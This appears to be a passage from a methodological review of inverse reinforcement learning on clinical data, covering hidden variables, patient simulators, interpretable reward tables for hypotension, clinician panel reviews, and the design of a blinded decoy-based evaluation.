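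Some departures from the assumed choice rule are less serious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, within limits, a demonstrator who is more random or less random than the method assumes changes only the scale of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not assume near-optimal demonstrators. It uses several, each with a stated limit on how far they may fall short of optimal, and rules out any reward under which one of them would exceed their limit. The researcher knows these limits in a simulation, but in a hospital someone would have to specify how far each doctor's decisions may fall short.

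### When the records leave something out

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a hidden variable. Doctors always choose treatment A for the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B for the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors' choices were poor, even though all of them were right.

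Benac and colleagues also ran the test on simulated patients with glioma, a brain tumour. The planted reward favours shrinking the tumour and penalises the dose of chemotherapy, and the clinician decides each month for 30 months whether to treat. They generated 500 courses of treatment and withheld progressively more of the patient's condition from the method. Action matching was 93.7% when the method had every measurement except the amount of quiescent (non-dividing) tumour tissue, and fell to 87.9% when it had only the month.

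The drop was only six percentage points, even though the method had no measurements of the tumour. The simulated clinicians treated on a fairly regular schedule, so the month alone predicted most decisions. Benac and colleagues knew the planted reward but did not report how far the inferred rewards were from it, so the study does not show how much hiding the measurements distorted the inferred goals.

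Their own method estimates how much information may be missing. It first infers one reward for all patients, then looks for the smallest adjustment for each patient that makes the decisions look optimal. The average adjustment grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as they hid more information. On 1,684 MIMIC-IV admissions with low blood pressure, the average was 5.63 with all the recorded variables and 13.66 with only the time. With all the variables, the adjustments raised action matching from 63% to 89%.

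The method fits each patient's adjustment to the same decisions that it then explains, so the 89% does not measure prediction. It has up to 120 coefficients per admission, compared with an average of about 59 decisions, although a penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero. The method also assumes that the clinicians were near-optimal, so if two doctors disagree about identical patients, it attributes the disagreement to missing information. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that whether to blame the records or the doctors depends on which of the two one trusts more.

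A hidden variable can also make the transition model inaccurate. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) hides diabetes in the sepsis simulator that Chang and colleagues used. Estimates that ignored it were inaccurate, especially for diabetic patients, because the averaged transition model mostly describes people without diabetes. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025), a simulated clinician acts on information that the data omit, and a model that corrects for this is more accurate than simple averaging at all but the earliest steps. Neither study infers a reward, but a reward-inference method that relied on the averaged model would start from the same errors.

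*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden variables that the expert could see from those that nobody saw. A planted test should also separate them, because hiding what the clinician saw makes good decisions look inconsistent, while a factor that nobody saw can bias estimated treatment effects without making any decision look odd.

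### Simulators fitted to real records

Researchers can also make the simulated patients more realistic. Chan, Bica and colleagues (2021), in *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment*, criticise hand-made simulators, including the sepsis one, for simplifications that are unlikely to carry over to real settings. Their software, Medkit, generates artificial patients using neural networks trained on records from general wards and intensive care units.

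Medkit keeps the model of the patient separate from the model of the clinician, so researchers can plant a reward of their choice in any of the patient models. Other settings can break assumptions by making the clinician overlook a variable or rely on events further in the past, mixing several clinicians together, varying how consistent each one is, hiding variables from the researcher, or adding recording errors.

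Chan and colleagues checked how realistic their artificial patients were on the ward data in two ways. They trained a model on artificial patients and tested it on real ones, where it scored 0.88 to 0.96 for three of the four patient models and 0.56 to 0.67 for the simplest. They also trained a classifier to tell artificial patients from real ones. They describe its score as an AUROC, but the values for the three better models, 0.17 to 0.26, would then be worse than chance. These values are probably distances from 0.5, which would mean the classifier could often spot the artificial patients.

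These checks cover patients under the treatment that clinicians actually gave. A planted reward can lead to quite different treatment, and the simulator then has to predict responses that are rare in its training records. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Medkit is limited by how well its models predict outcomes under a chosen policy.

The test could also be circular. One of Medkit's patient models is the counterfactual recurrent network that Bica and colleagues use in their method. If the same kind of network generates the patients and then learns how they respond, the test largely assumes a good transition model again. Generating patients with one of Medkit's other models would avoid this.

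In one demonstration, Chan and colleagues varied how consistently the simulated clinician behaved. Behaviour cloning did worst, by a small margin, when the clinician was consistent, but it did best on average when the clinician was most erratic. A ranking of methods from one simulated clinician may therefore not hold for another. None of the demonstrations measures how well a method recovers a planted reward, although Chan and colleagues designed the software partly for that.

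### The case for simple simulators

Simple simulators are still in use. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the sepsis simulator to 128 states so that the true rewards, values and best policy can be computed exactly. With a fitted simulator, researchers usually have to train the expert as well. If that training falls short, the expert's behaviour does not fully reflect the planted reward, and researchers may blame the inference method for errors that come from the expert.

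The better argument for simple simulators is that we can still use them to reject a method. A method that fails even when all four assumptions hold is unlikely to cope with hospital records, where all four are in doubt. This is true even if the simulator is unrealistic, though the lack of realism does weaken any claim that a method will work in a hospital because it worked in the simulator.

A method can fail a planted test because the simulated decisions contain too little information about the reward. For example, Chang and colleagues' linear models got the direction of the glucose reward wrong, but the treatments may have affected glucose too little for any method to recover it. Researchers can test this by calculating how probable the simulated decisions are under the planted reward and under the inferred one. If the decisions are much more probable under the planted reward, the method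 missed something it could have found. If they are equally probable under both, a different method would need other information to do better.

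## Low blood pressure in intensive care: an intensivist reads the inferred reward

Clinicians know things about their goals that their recorded decisions do not reveal, so showing a clinician the inferred reward can provide more information. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez did this with a reward for managing low blood pressure, and a practising intensivist told them which parts made sense. They had to restrict the form of the reward to make it readable, and the restricted version predicted treatment less well.

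They used the records of 16,502 MIMIC-III patients over the age of 15, each with between 6 and 360 hours of data, and divided every stay into 30-minute steps. The two treatments, vasopressors and fluids, each had five dose levels, giving 25 combinations. The patient's state included 18 measurements, 18 flags showing whether each measurement was new, and 11 fixed facts such as age and severity scores at admission. They set aside a fifth of the patients for testing.

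The method is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, as in the sepsis simulator, adapted to hospital records. To predict what happens after a treatment, it finds similar patients who received that treatment and copies what happened next to one of them. These copied outcomes are least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, so the policy search starts from a behaviour clone. The discriminator compares real patients with simulated ones, so it can also learn to detect flaws in the simulation, and some of the inferred reward may reflect those flaws.

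### A reward with 243 entries

In interviews, intensivists told Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez that they think of a measurement as acceptable or concerning more than as a point on a scale, so the readable reward is a table. Clinicians helped choose its five measurements: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) and lactate (which rises when tissues get too little oxygen). Each can be low, medium or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, each with its own reward.

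The researchers set the number of ranges, but the algorithm learned the cut-offs between them, using a design from *Deep Neural Decision Trees* (2018). For each measurement, the network produces one number per range, with nearly all the weight on the range the patient is in. Multiplying one number from each measurement, in every combination, gives 243 products, which weight the 243 entries. If the patient is well inside all five ranges, one product is close to 1 and the reward is effectively the matching entry. Near a cut-off, the reward blends neighbouring entries, and this smoothness lets the algorithm adjust the cut-offs gradually.

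The design does not scale to many measurements. With three ranges for each of the 18, the table would have about 387 million entries. Even 243 entries are a lot to read, so Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez penalised the total size of the entries, which pushes poorly supported ones towards zero. About 73 entries kept a non-trivial value. An entry near zero may mean that clinicians are indifferent to a combination, or only that few patients had it. Software that planned with the table would treat both cases the same, and might rank a rare, dangerous combination with a reward of 0 above a common, mildly bad one with −0.2.

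The table also has no penalty for treatment, because its entries depend only on the patient's condition. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez give the example of an intensivist who says a vasopressor is for raising blood pressure but forgets to mention keeping the dose low to avoid drug-induced shock. Their table can't represent that second goal either.

In the two-state ward, the drug raises the chance of normal pressure by 50 percentage points when pressure is low and by 5 when it is already normal. Without a drug cost, the advantage of giving the drug at normal pressure is always a tenth of its advantage at low pressure. A reward that correctly predicted that clinicians give the drug in 90% of low-pressure hours would also predict that they give it in 55% of normal-pressure hours, but they gave it in only 34%.

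In the hospital data, most mismatches occurred at high doses. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that the five measurements and their ranges are too coarse for extreme cases, but the missing dose penalty could also contribute.

### What readability cost

They compared the table with an unrestricted reward, a neural network that nobody could read:

| Policy | Held-out decisions matched |
|---|---|
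| Behaviour clone that started the search | 73.69% |
| Policy from the unrestricted reward | 71.08% |
| Policy from the readable table | 64.43% |

Both rewards predicted treatment less well than the clone. The readable reward was a further 6.65 percentage points less accurate than the other, a difference of about one decision in 15. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez call this a small sacrifice, while Chang and colleagues call the performance much lower and blame the limit of five measurements.

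Some of the agreement may be left over from the clone, since both searches started from it. This effect can be large. Chang and colleagues' later model of low blood pressure matched 74.7% of decisions when they kept the policy close to a clone early in training, and 12.9% when they did not.

The overall match rate is also hard to judge because a few of the 25 combinations account for most of the data. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez therefore looked at each combination separately. When the policies were wrong, they tended to be one dose level off for one of the two treatments, which is some evidence that they had learned more than to pick the most common action.

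The intensivist reviewed only the table, because there was no clear way to summarise the unrestricted reward. The researchers had tried to approximate it with a decision tree of 243 leaves, but the typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the rewards were spread evenly over that scale, guessing zero every time would give a typical error of 0.58. The unrestricted reward predicted treatment better than the table did, but the intensivist's approval of the table does not extend to it.

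### What the intensivist accepted and rejected

The intensivist looked at a heatmap of the rewards and at the learned cut-offs, and compared the cut-offs with the levels at which clinicians step up treatment.

| Part of the reward | His response |
|---|---|
| Higher blood pressure and urine output earn more | Accepted, as the goal of giving vasopressors and fluids |
| Upper cut-off for blood pressure | Accepted |
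| Lower cut-off for urine output | Accepted, because it matched the level at which he would act |
| Lower cut-off for blood pressure, near 47 mmHg | Lower than he expected, but possibly a level to avoid |
| Unexpected cut-offs for other measurements | Perhaps because the treatments mainly target blood pressure and urine output |
| General trends in heart rate, lactate and creatinine | Consistent with his idea of better health |
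| Creatinine sometimes penalised over blood pressure | Rejected |

The intensivist rejected the creatinine entries, which at least shows that he was willing to reject part of the reward. His reason was that vasopressors and fluids can do much less about creatinine than about blood pressure. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that these entries are wrong because the reward only approximates what clinicians do.

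His approval of the rest is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because clinicians had already helped choose the measurements and the format. The algorithm did have to find the directions itself, and random guesses would get all five right only one time in 32. But any reward that scores healthier patients higher would also get them right, even if it misstated every trade-off between measurements. A standard severity score with its sign reversed would probably have done well too.

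He also knew that the table was the study's result, and he had no false reward to compare it with. How much this matters depends on how often he would have approved a plausible but false reward. Suppose the table had a 50% chance of being faithful before he saw it, and he would accept a faithful reward 90% of the time. His approval raises that chance to only 60% if he would also accept a false reward 60% of the time, but to 90% if he would accept a false one 10% of the time. A blinded review that included false rewards could estimate how often he accepts them.

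Some of his comments address the reward's desirability more than its fidelity. An intensivist can see lower lactate as a sign of better health even if clinicians weren't trying to lower it when they chose a dose.

### Explaining a surprise after seeing it

The cut-off near 47 mmHg is far below the usual target of 65 mmHg. It is also below the 60 to 65 mmHg that the 2026 sepsis guidelines suggest for older patients, according to CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship*. The intensivist's explanation was that a clinician might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. This is sound in principle, because when a reward penalises a bad outcome, the resulting policy will act before that outcome occurs.

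But he explained the number after seeing it, and other numbers would have been just as easy to explain. A cut-off of 65 would have matched the target, and 75 could have been a safety margin. It is hard to name a plausible cut-off that would have counted against the reward.

The other measurements have the same problem. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez attributed cut-offs that looked wrong to the fact that vasopressors and fluids do not mainly target these measurements, and suggested that clinicians might be implicitly protecting the ones whose trends looked right, so either a strong or a weak signal would have been acceptable.

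People are good at producing such explanations. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites evidence from cognitive science that people give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes someone has secretly manipulated. It also notes that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their own judgments. This is a problem for a clinician's review, since one reason to infer rewards is that clinicians cannot fully state their goals. However, recognising a goal is often easier than recalling it. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez say the table included features the intensivist might not have remembered to list.

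To find out whether 47 needs an explanation, researchers could fix the cut-off at 60, refit the rest of the table, and see whether the held-out decisions become less probable. If they don't, the records give no reason to prefer 47 to 60, and the number may be an accident of training.

A case from pneumonia shows a more useful kind of explanation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that learned from patient records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors told researchers that the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. These doctors also explained the pattern after seeing it, but their explanation made a claim about where patients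 went, which researchers could check in admission records. Caruana and colleagues suspect a similar cause for two other odd results, involving chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and want further investigation before anyone removes them from the model.

Clinicians also reviewed policies for treating low blood pressure in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021). They could suggest whether each recommendation made sense or came from a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both treatment and outcome. The researchers derived the policies from three hand-written rewards. One depended on blood pressure and urine output, one on the estimated probability of death, and one only on whether the patient survived. The policies were largely similar to each other and to what clinicians did.

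The researchers took this as evidence that their method was robust, but it is a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward. If three such different goals lead to similar treatment, the treatment is weak evidence of which goal clinicians had. A reviewer would probably find all three reasonable too.

### Running the search again

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also ran their model more than once. The combinations with extreme rewards, near 1 or −1, were similar across runs, but the order of the small and intermediate rewards varied. This roughly matches the intensivist's review, in which he agreed with the rewards at both extremes and found the faults in between.

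Disagreement between runs is evidence against reading an entry literally. If one run ranks a raised creatinine as worse than a moderately low blood pressure and the next run reverses them, the two runs can't both be right about what clinicians prefer. But random variation will cause some reordering. If it moves each entry by about 0.05, entries of 0.10 and 0.14 will often swap places, while entries of 0.9 and −0.9 never will. The spread of each entry across runs would be more informative than the order.

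Agreement between runs is weaker evidence for an entry, because the runs share the same records, measurements, transition model and assumptions about clinicians. In the earlier bleeding example, every run would return the exaggerated weight of roughly 50.

Repeating the search on the same patients shows only how much the result depends on chance in training. Caruana and colleagues trained their pneumonia model 100 times on resampled patients and plotted the spread around each curve. The same procedure would put error bars on a reward table and show which entries depend on a handful of patients.

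The stable entries are also the least informative, because intensivists already know that low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate are bad together. It is harder to determine how much of one problem clinicians will accept to reduce another, and the answer depends heavily on the intermediate entries.

### What inspection can catch

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge most of these limits. They accept that other readable rewards might also explain the decisions, that the latest measurements may not fully describe a patient, and that the records mix many clinicians' decisions. They argue that a readable reward still protects against catastrophic results because people can inspect it and throw out the parts that make no sense. They offer the table as a starting point for clinicians who want to define a reward.

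The pneumonia case supports the first part of this defence. In the 1990s, neural networks predicted deaths more accurately than logistic regression, but researchers judged them too risky to use because nobody could see what they had learned besides the asthma rule. In the readable model, someone could delete the asthma term. Its graph for heart rate also showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The readable model predicted slightly better than the less readable alternatives, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.846 for a random forest, so readability does not always reduce accuracy.

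Inspection works less well as a test of fidelity, because it catches only errors that look wrong. An intensivist would probably reject the shaped reward on the two-state ward, even though it predicts the same treatments as the true reward, but might accept the weight of 50 on bleeding as ordinary caution. Missing goals are also easy to overlook. For example, the intensivist's reported comments don't mention that the table has no penalty for high doses.

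Clinicians may also fail to act on a visible flaw. In a randomised study, the explanations that accompanied a biased diagnostic model highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model seriously reduced clinicians' performance and that the explanations did not help them recover. But those clinicians were diagnosing patients, and someone whose only task is to find faults in a reward would probably notice more.

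The table is easier to justify as a starting point, because a clinician can correct it without knowing whether it is faithful. The intensivist said that seeing it made him more confident about choosing a reward for reinforcement learning. If he corrected the creatinine entries, the new table might be better for patients, but it would combine his judgment with what the algorithm inferred. To find out whether his corrections also described his colleagues' decisions, researchers would have to recompute the table's policy and measure how well it matched the records.

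## Alzheimer's diagnosis studies: what clinician panels were asked

A single intensivist may be unusually generous or strict, so it makes sense to ask several clinicians. Two studies of Alzheimer's diagnosis did this, one with nine clinicians and the other with five. But both asked which presentation of a model was easier to understand, which a clinician can answer without judging whether the model is right.

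### A map of the doctor's beliefs

*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) used records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. Patients had visits every six months, and at each one the doctor decided whether to order an MRI scan. After exclusions, the data covered 1,626 patients, typically with three visits each.

INTERPOLE infers how a doctor's beliefs about a patient change with each test result, and which beliefs lead the doctor to order a scan. It does not infer a reward. A belief consists of three probabilities, for normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. Because these add up to 1, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and complete uncertainty in the middle. A patient's history is then a path through the triangle.

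The method also gives each action, "scan" and "no scan", a point of its own. The closer the doctor's belief is to that point, the more probable the action:

*P(a|b) ∝ exp(−η × squared distance from b to the point for a)*

Here *b* is the belief and η sets how consistently the doctor follows the rule. With η = 1 and squared distances of 0.2 to "scan" and 0.8 to "no scan", the doctor orders a scan 65% of the time. Beliefs equally far from both points form the decision boundary, a line where the chance of a scan is 50%. Hüyük and colleagues prefer this to a reward because a reward describes the task as a whole and doesn't directly show what the doctor will do for a particular patient.

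### Nine clinicians, two questions

The nine clinicians came from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China. They saw a short presentation on the data, reward functions and the triangle, and nobody told them which method was the researchers' own. They then answered two multiple-choice questions, each of which stated a hypothesis and asked which picture expressed it most readily.

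| Subject | Options | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's history | Latest result and action; full list of results and actions; path through the triangle | All nine chose the path |
| The policy for ordering scans | Reward function; decision boundary | Two chose the reward, seven the boundary |

The clinicians did not have to believe the hypothesis to answer. One disagreed with the first question's suggestion that an MRI had made a patient's cognitive impairment apparent. The clinician replied that worsening scores on a dementia rating scale had already shown the impairment, and that guidelines recommend MRI to exclude other causes, such as those that need surgery. The clinician still chose the triangle because it best described what they called "your (false) hypothesis", and the survey counted this as a vote for the triangle.

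The objection also affects one of the study's main findings. Hüyük and colleagues estimate that 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary, because no result would have changed the doctor's belief much. But the model has only three states, and none represents a cause that surgery could treat. If doctors ordered scans to rule out such causes, a scan could be worthwhile even if it did not change the doctor's belief about those three states.

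Other comments suggest that some of the votes were for pictures in general. One clinician wrote, "I always prefer pictures to tables", and another that a diagram is always better than none. A third chose the boundary but thought doctors were more familiar with the other option. The reward shown also came from a method that predicted the scans only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.60 for INTERPOLE. Because the vote compared a single display of this weak reward with a single display of the alternative, a better reward or a clearer display might have done better.

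### Five clinicians, scores out of ten

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) models the same scan decisions with a decision tree that changes between visits as the patient's history grows. The researchers asked five practising UK clinicians of different seniority to score, out of ten, how well they could understand each model's decision-making process. The procedure followed the earlier survey, and again the clinicians did not know which method the researchers had developed.

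| Model | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tree, latest visit only | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| POETREE, adapts to history | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| INTERPOLE, decision boundaries | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 |

The clinicians gave their highest score to a model that predicted scans only slightly better than guessing. They gave a very low score to the neural network, the second-best predictor. That isn't surprising, since they saw its summary of each patient's history as eight unexplained numbers per visit. INTERPOLE, which had scored 0.60 in its own paper, did worse than guessing here on almost the same patients, but the panel still found it fairly easy to understand.

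The survey did not ask clinicians to score any method that infers a reward, but in their comments they said that reward functions and belief updates represented medical thinking less faithfully than trees did, and that the flow chart was closest to their own approach to care. These comments are the closest thing to evidence about fidelity that either panel reported. But they concern only the form of the model, and a tree with the wrong thresholds would look just as much like a flow chart.

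Pace and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable result would need more participants. One of the five clinicians surveyed also helped them turn a published guideline into a decision tree, which they used as a starting point for POETREE in a separate experiment. If this happened before the survey, that clinician may have guessed which method was theirs.

### A simulated doctor who trusts a test too much

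Hüyük and colleagues did test whether their explanations were correct, but with a simulated doctor. Each simulated patient is equally likely to be healthy or diseased. At every step, the doctor either orders another test or stops and gives a diagnosis. The test wrongly flags 40% of healthy patients. It also misses 40% of diseased patients, but the doctor believes it misses only 20%.

A negative result is really 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely in a healthy patient as in a diseased one. The doctor thinks it is 0.6/0.2 = 3 times as likely. Starting from even odds, two negative results give:

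- In the doctor's mind: 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90% confidence that the patient is healthy
- In reality: 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%

The doctor tends to stop testing after two negative results and declare the patient healthy. INTERPOLE and one of the comparison methods both reproduced this habit, but they inferred different confidence thresholds. The comparison method first estimated the test's real accuracy from the data, and therefore inferred that the doctor was satisfied with about 70% confidence. INTERPOLE estimated the doctor's beliefs and decision boundaries together and recovered the correct figure of about 90%.

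The difference affects the goals a researcher would infer. Suppose, for simplicity, that the doctor has to choose between the two diagnoses without further tests. A doctor who needs 90% confidence to declare a patient healthy is treating a missed disease as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If 69% is enough, the ratio is only 2.25. A researcher who assumed that the doctor understood the test would therefore understate the doctor's concern about missed disease by a factor of four. The mistaken belief makes the doctor look too careless, the opposite of its effect in the earlier bleeding example, where clinicians looked too cautious.

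Hüyük and colleagues measured these errors with two scores. Belief mismatch adds up the differences between the doctor's actual beliefs and the inferred ones over the steps, and policy mismatch does the same for the probabilities of each action. When the simulated doctor understood the test, a reward-inference method predicted when the doctor would stop almost as well as INTERPOLE did, with an error of 5.42 compared with INTERPOLE's 5.38. But its belief mismatch was over forty times as large, at 0.0261 compared with 0.0006. With the overconfident doctor, the belief mismatches were 0.0849 and 0.0038.

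The researchers could not calculate either score for the Alzheimer's records, because nobody knows what those doctors believed or how probable each action was. They could only score how well the methods predicted the recorded scans, and the methods differed much less on that measure.

The simulation also made INTERPOLE's task easier. The simulated doctor followed the kind of rule that the method assumes, and in the overconfident case the researchers supplied what the doctor believed before any tests. They did this because they had found that different starting beliefs and different views of the test could explain the same behaviour. For example, a doctor who understands the test but starts out 80% sure that the patient is healthy also reaches 90% after two negative results. In a real clinic, somebody would have to find out those starting beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues say that INTERPOLE identifies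 how a person is effectively behaving, not the person's real intentions.

### How little nine answers settle

Seven out of nine is 78%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 97%, so the result is compatible with most clinicians in the population preferring reward functions. If clinicians were evenly divided, a panel of nine would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 18% of the time (two-sided *p* = 0.18). With 70 votes out of 90, the interval would narrow to roughly 68% to 86%.

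The unanimous answer to the first question is stronger evidence, with an interval from 66% to 100%. These intervals are valid only if the panel is a random sample of clinicians, which is doubtful because its members agreed to take part in a machine-learning survey.

The panel also agreed less than "seven out of nine" suggests. On the second question, 22 of the 36 possible pairs of panelists, or 61%, gave the same answer. If the panelists had answered by coin toss, 50% of pairs would have matched on average.

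### A review that could fail

No answer to either survey could have counted against a model's accuracy. A panel could test accuracy if researchers showed it the inferred reward mixed with three decoys, other rewards that fit the recorded decisions about equally well. Such decoys should be easy to find, and the ventilator study already had one, the reward with equal weights.

The decoys need to look plausible. Reviewers would immediately discard the two-state ward's shaped reward, which would leave them fewer options. A better decoy would weight kidney function slightly more and blood pressure slightly less.

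The review could then go as follows:

1. Before seeing any reward, each reviewer writes down where the cut-offs should be and how much of one problem they would accept to reduce another. They also choose treatments for some new cases in which the four rewards recommend different things.
2. The researchers show all four rewards in the same format, in a different random order for each reviewer. Nobody who helped to build the model takes part.
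3. Each reviewer picks the reward closest to what they and their colleagues try to achieve, and then answers separately whether even that one is close enough.
4. The researchers reveal which reward was the inferred one only after everyone has answered.

The written predictions would prevent explanations like the one the intensivist gave for the 47 mmHg cut-off after seeing it. The new cases could separate rewards that agree on current patients by describing a drug that works less often than the usual one. Stating the drug's success rate in the case would also make reviewers less likely to choose based on a mistaken belief about it. The separate question in the third step allows for the real possibility that all four rewards are wrong, because, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the features in a reward inevitably miss things the expert cared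 about.

A reviewer who guesses has a 25% chance of picking the inferred reward from the four options. If nine reviewers guess independently, the chance that five or more pick it is about 0.049, so five is a reasonable pass mark. The researchers have to decide which reward they are testing before they see the votes. The chance that at least one of the four gets five or more votes is four times as high, or about 20%, and someone who saw the votes first could easily find reasons to favour the winner. Nine colleagues from one department may share habits, in which case their votes are not independent and 0.049 is too low.

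Nine reviewers are still too few for a failure to be informative. If each had a 50% chance of recognising the right reward, twice the rate for guessing, the panel would reach the five votes needed to pass only half the time. With thirty reviewers, a pass mark of 13 keeps the chance of passing by guesswork below 5%, and a panel whose members each had that 50% chance would pass about 82% of the time.

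The researchers should also report how the other votes were split among the decoys. Suppose five reviewers pick the inferred reward and the other four all pick the same decoy. The inferred reward passes, but the decoy is a serious rival, or perhaps the panel contains two groups with different goals. If the four votes are scattered across several decoys, both explanations are less likely. If all nine reviewers pick the same decoy, they agree perfectly but the inferred reward has failed, so agreement alone does not measure whether the reward is right.

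### Do clinicians know what drives their decisions?

A clinician can pick the wrong reward in good faith, because people don't always know why they make their decisions. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) tested this with 35 family doctors around Plymouth, England. The doctors read 130 imaginary cases of raised cholesterol, each described by 13 facts, and rated how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers used regression to estimate how much weight each doctor gave to each fact, then asked the doctors how much weight they thought they had given it. The researchers obtained usable ratings from 33 doctors and interviewed 34.

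| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe | Doctors whose ratings showed a significant effect in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 of 34 | 31 of 33 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 of 34 | 7 of 33 |
| Diabetes | 28 of 34 | 20 of 33 |
| Signs of arteriosclerosis | 28 of 34 | 6 of 33 |
| High blood pressure | 27 of 34 | 7 of 33 |

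Doctors who said they had ignored a fact usually had, but those who said they had used one might not have. Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew these risk factors mattered but could not weigh so many at once.

The gap is probably smaller than the table implies, because a small real effect can fail to reach statistical significance. If the 13 facts together explained half of the variation in a doctor's ratings, a weight would have to exceed about 0.13 to be significant, and the average weight for family history was 0.06. The regression would also miss a doctor who considered family history only in certain patients. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol that uses similar methods, notes that a linear model can predict a physician's judgments accurately without necessarily showing what the physician was thinking.

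A later experiment closely resembled the decoy review. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated themselves than the one researchers had calculated from their decisions. If doctors have trouble recognising even their own account of how they prescribe, a review might fail because of the reviewers' poor recognition rather than a flaw in the reward.

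In a second experiment, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before deciding. What they looked at resembled what they said had influenced them, but not what had actually affected their judgments. The researchers suggest that doctors may know what they pay attention to but not how much it changes their decisions. An intensivist who always checks lactate might therefore favour a reward that weights lactate heavily, even if lactate rarely alters the dose.

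For this reason, the treatments that reviewers choose in the new cases may be better evidence than the reward they pick, although deciding on paper differs from deciding at the bedside. Reviewers could also report how they decide. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* compared models fitted to participants' choices with participants' own reports of the weights they thought they had used and whether they had followed a simple rule of thumb. A clinician who treats every pressure below 65 mmHg is following such a rule rather than weighing anything, and might reject all four rewards for that reason.

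Even if the reviewers knew their own goals perfectly and picked the inferred reward, those goals might not be good ones. Zhao notes that learning a reward from people's preferences still leaves the normative choice of what to aim for. In the cholesterol study, 11 of the 33 doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers, who are at higher risk of heart disease. Some doctors thought the drug would be wasted while the patient smoked, some hoped that withholding it would make the patient quit, and others saw no reason to help people who wouldn't help themselves. A reward inferred from these doctors' decisions could include a penalty for treating smokers. The doctors might well recognise it as their own, but the hospital would still have to decide whether to build it into software.

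## Low blood pressure again: comparing inferred rewards with guidelines

Researchers can compare an inferred reward with published guidelines, a check that doesn't depend on how well clinicians understand their own goals. Chang and colleagues did this when they moved from simulated sepsis to hospital records of low blood pressure. Their linear and curved rewards predicted treatment equally well, but the linear one often assigned a higher reward when patients got sicker.

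They used 9,404 MIMIC-III stays in which an adult received at least two treatments in the first 72 hours. They divided each stay into two-hour steps because they expected fluids and vasopressors to take effect within that time. At each step, the clinician chooses a level of fluids and a level of vasopressor (none, low, medium or high for each), giving 16 combinations.

The policy has 73 inputs, including 29 measurements, flags for missing values and the patient's recent treatments. The reward depends only on the 29 measurements at the next step, so it can't penalize a high dose or set a different target for an older patient.

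### Two rewards with the same score

These are the percentages of held-out decisions that each policy matched:

| Form of the reward | Depends on next state | Depends on current state |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| Additive (curved) | 74.7 | 74.2 |
| Neural network | 74.4 | 73.8 |

A behaviour clone matched 72.0%. The linear and curved rewards on the next state differed by 0.1 points, less than their standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3 points.

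Chang and colleagues then compared these two rewards with the normal range for each measurement. For mean arterial pressure and lactate, they also had a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study by Futoma and colleagues, and they treated it as the ground truth.

| Measurement | Normal range used | Curved reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | 70 to 100 | Rises above 65, falls after 100 | Rises slightly |
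| Lactate | Up to 2 | Drops sharply beyond 2 | Rises with lactate |
| Systolic pressure | 90 to 180 | Low when pressure is low, but still high near 200 | Falls as pressure rises |
| Consciousness score (3 is deep coma, 15 is alert) | None listed | Rises steadily | Falls |
| Blood oxygen | 75 to 100 | Drops just above 100, but high below 80 | Opposite trend |
| Potassium | 2.5 to 5.1 | Roughly follows the range | Opposite trend |

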